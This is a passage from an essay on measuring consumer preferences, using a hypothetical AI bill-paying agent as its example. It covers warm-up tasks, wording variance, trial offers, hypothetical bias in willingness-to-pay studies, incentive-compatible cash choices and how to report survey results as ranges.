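|---|---|---|
| Pictures of dollar bills instead of clouds, when choosing a backpack | 35.6 | −21.5 |
| Instructions to keep one holiday booking instead of cancelling one | 20.1 | 3.2 |
| An extra, clearly inferior hotel | 24.0 | −7.1 |
| An extra, clearly inferior hotel, with students writing their own lists | 20.1 | 2.7 |

All four effects shrank or reversed. But the groups were small, and the drops in the holiday experiment and the one with self-written lists could easily be due to chance. A list may also change what people prefer. When there were only two hotels, 82% of students who had read a list chose the one that the inferior third hotel was meant to help, compared with 55% of those without a list. Adding the inferior hotel therefore had little room to raise the share among students who had read a list.

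For the bill agent, the list might explain that such agents can ask before every payment, only before large ones, or never. The company would have to write the list, because people who know nothing about a product can't list its possible features. The company should be careful with prices, since a list that runs up to $40 a month could act as an anchor. It could test for this by showing different price ranges to random parts of the sample.

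Making realistic decisions is a more demanding warm-up. Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014), in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, studied preferences for cars described by 53 aspects and mobile phones described by 22. In varying order, participants made choices, answered structured questions and described what they wanted in their own words. One to three weeks later, they said which cars or phones they would consider. Hauser and colleagues conclude that people learn what they want by making realistic decisions, and that hard enough decisions make their answers more accurate and longer lasting. People who had to put their preferences into words first were worse at describing them, even after a chance to reflect.

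Those were familiar kinds of product, and considering a car is not the same as buying it. A 1980 study that Carlson and Bond describe compared school pupils' answers to a survey about colleges with their applications a year later. Before the survey, some pupils saw a list of college features and sample profiles, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their applications better than other pupils' answers did.

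Other warm-ups teach people about the product or the task. In *Using Warm-Up Stages Before Measuring Preferences for Innovative Products* (Bühren, Helm and Pabst, 2011), people learned about a new product category either on their own or in a laboratory, then took a test to check that they were suitable respondents. Both methods worked, but independent research worked slightly better. A company forecasting sales should not exclude the people who fail such a test, because some of them will be customers. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a longer process, in which people learn the method on an unrelated task, practise on a familiar decision and then turn to the real one. This process seemed to stop people from giving too much weight to the most prominent consideration, but the test involved only two people, both managers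 of oyster habitats.

If describing a preference too early interferes with working it out, the company should collect first reactions and considered views from different people. It can randomly assign half of its sample to answer straight away and half to make practice choices first, such as between a cheap agent that pays automatically and a more expensive one that asks permission. Comparing the two groups shows how much the practice changes the average answer, but not whose answers it changes.

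### Six wordings instead of one

The main question is whether people would let the agent pay their bills. The company could call it an AI agent, a digital assistant or bill-paying software, and could mention the time it saves before or after its access to a bank account. All of these are reasonable, and nobody can say which is correct. If the company tests only one version, it cannot tell how much the wording and order affected the result.

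A larger sample does not solve this problem. If each respondent sees one wording and equal numbers see each, the typical error in the average result is:

total error = √(sampling variance + wording variance / number of wordings)

Sampling variance comes from the luck of who is in the sample. With 1,000 people and 50% support, it is 50 × 50/1,000, or 2.5 (in squared percentage points). If results from different reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 6 points, the wording variance is 36. A survey with one wording has an error of √(2.5 + 36), or about 6.2 points. Averaging the results from six wordings divides the wording variance by six, which reduces the error to √(2.5 + 6), or about 2.9 points.

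| People | Wordings | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 250 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 2.9 |

Surveying ten times as many people barely reduces the error if they all read the same wording. A survey of 250 people that uses six wordings gives a better estimate than a survey of 10,000 people that uses one.

The formula assumes that the six wordings are a fair sample of the reasonable ones. If the company's marketing team writes them all, they may share a flattering tone that averaging won't remove. It would be safer to have a consumer group write some versions too, and to draw six at random before anyone sees a result. The versions also need to describe the same product. An agent that asks before each payment is a different product from one that doesn't, and participants in the industry forum on AI agents cared a great deal about the difference.

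Wording matters less when the company compares two designs using the same words, because an effect that raises support for both equally cancels out. Six groups of about 167 people are a poor way to find the best phrase, because the difference in support between any two groups has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

The company should also randomise the order of the questions and the answer options, and record which order each person saw. Asking about fraud just before the main question might lower support for the agent. The company can measure this effect by comparing people who answered the fraud question before the main one with people who answered it afterwards.

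### A trial and a second answer

Respondents may say yes to the agent while picturing a simple reminder service, or no while picturing software that empties their bank accounts. A trial can correct both misunderstandings. *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2020) gives the example of a buyer who learns from test drives that she had undervalued boot space and overvalued a sunroof. Similarly, a household might discover that it cares more about knowing what the agent has done than about cheaper suppliers.

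As with the free rides in driverless cars, the company should offer the trial to a random half of the people who did the warm-up, then compare everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted, with the other half. A two-month trial would cover at least two rounds of monthly bills. It should include some awkward cases, such as a disputed charge or a month with too little money in the account, because people who see only easy payments may become confident without learning much. If the agent isn't ready, the company can demonstrate the same cases, though people won't experience relying on the agent.

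After two months, both halves answer the main question again. The half not offered a trial shows how much opinions change because of news, repetition or chance, and any further change in the other half is probably due to the offer. The retest correlation in the half not offered a trial shows whether individual answers last. A retest with the same wording can miss a framing effect, so the company should reword the question for a random half of that group. If the people who get the new wording match their earlier answers much less closely than the rest of the group does, some of the apparent stability came from repeating the same wording.

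### When the answer costs money

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay in a survey, where no money changes hands, and what they actually pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both for the same product or service, and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. An earlier review of 28 studies by Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual values of 1.35. Both figures are well below the factor of two or three that many researchers had assumed.

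Textbooks on pricing often advise against asking people directly what they would pay. They recommend having people choose between products that differ in price and other features, then using the choices to estimate what each feature is worth. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that this indirect method overstates what people will pay by more than direct questions do. For everyday goods, they estimate that direct questions overstate it by 9% and the indirect method by 19%. For speciality goods, which take a lot of effort to find and compare, the figures are 28% and 40%. They suggest that coherent arbitrariness may explain the difference, because the indirect method has people make many choices in a row.

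Innovative products showed no more bias than established ones once the analysis accounted for other differences, and letting people try a product first made no detectable difference either. This is only mildly reassuring for the bill agent. The estimate for innovation is compatible with anything from about 10% less exaggeration to 10% more. Nobody can measure a real price for a product that isn't ready to sell, so the studies don't cover ideas that never got that far. Speciality goods also tend to be complex and less familiar, so the estimate for that category may already include some of the effect of novelty.

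People might say that they would pay an average of $10 a month for the agent. Correcting this with the direct-question estimates would give $9.17 if the agent resembles an everyday good ($10/1.09) and $7.81 if it resembles a speciality good ($10/1.28). These corrections apply only to the average price and do not show how many people will subscribe.

Carson and Groves think the idea of hypothetical bias is confused. They call a question consequential if respondents believe their answers might influence a decision they care about. People then have a reason to think about their answers and use them to get what they want. When a question is inconsequential, they have no reason to prefer one answer to another, and economic theory doesn't predict what they will say. Many experiments on hypothetical bias compare a real payment with a question that changes nothing, so Carson and Groves consider the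 results irrelevant to real surveys, which governments and companies usually do use. *Consequentiality*, a later paper by Carson, Groves and the economist John List, reports a field experiment in which people voted on providing a public good, and the results fitted this theory.

People do not always answer consequential questions honestly, though. Someone who thinks she might like the bill agent has a good reason to sound enthusiastic, because her answer makes the company more likely to launch it and she can decide later whether to buy. Carson and Groves use this to explain why surveys tend to overpredict sales of new products. If they are right, telling respondents that their answers will decide whether the agent goes on sale could make them both take the survey more seriously and exaggerate more.

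Some researchers instead warn respondents that people often say yes in surveys and then don't pay. Stated willingness to pay often falls after such a warning, but Carson and Groves doubt that this makes the answers more accurate. A respondent might think less of the product after concluding that earlier buyers regretted their purchase. Carson and Groves see fewer problems with asking respondents to check that they could afford the product, although this too draws attention to the cost and away from the benefits.

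The best remedy is to make the answer binding. At the end of the study, the company could give each person ten choices, each between three months of the agent's service and a different sum of cash, from $3 to $30. A computer then picks one of the ten at random, and the person receives what they chose. Because any choice might be the real one, people gain nothing by exaggerating. Someone who chooses the service over $12 but not over $15 values it at between $4 and $5 a month. The range of sums could anchor people's answers, so a random half of the sample should see a different range.

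People may also find it easier to give up cash from a study than to pay from their own account, and asking them about a product can itself make them more likely to buy it. To forecast sales, the company should therefore also offer the agent at its normal price to a random group it has never surveyed.

### Reporting a range with its conditions

Suppose support among the 1,000 people who answered straight away was 41%, 45%, 47%, 51%, 55% and 61% under the six wordings, an average of 50%. A pollster would normally report a margin of error of about 3 points for a sample of this size, but that margin covers only chance variation in who took part.

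The company can estimate the effect of wording from the spread of the six results. Their variance is 52.4, of which about 15 would be expected by chance with groups of 167 people. The remaining 37.4 implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between wordings. The standard error of the average is √(52.4/6), or about 3 points. With only six wordings, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 2.6 instead of the usual 2, so it runs from about 42% to 58%.

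The other parts of the test answer different questions, so the company should report their results separately. A summary with invented figures might look like this:

| What people had done | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a short description | Would let the agent pay their bills | 50% (41% to 61% depending on wording) |
| Made practice choices first | Same question | 46% (40% to 53%) |
| Received the offer of a two-month trial | Same question, two months later | 39% (34% to 45%) |
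| Received no trial offer | Same question, two months later | 45% (39% to 52%) |
| Received the offer of a trial | Chose three months of service over $24 in cash | 14% |
| Never took part in the survey | Subscribed at $8 a month | 3% |

The advertising team needs the first row, and the finance department should plan around the last row. The engineers should ask why offering a trial reduced support by 6 points compared with no offer. A press release could accurately say that about half of people who had just read a short description said they would let the agent pay their bills, and that the share ranged from 41% to 61% depending on the wording. It would be wrong to say that half of the public wants AI to pay their bills.
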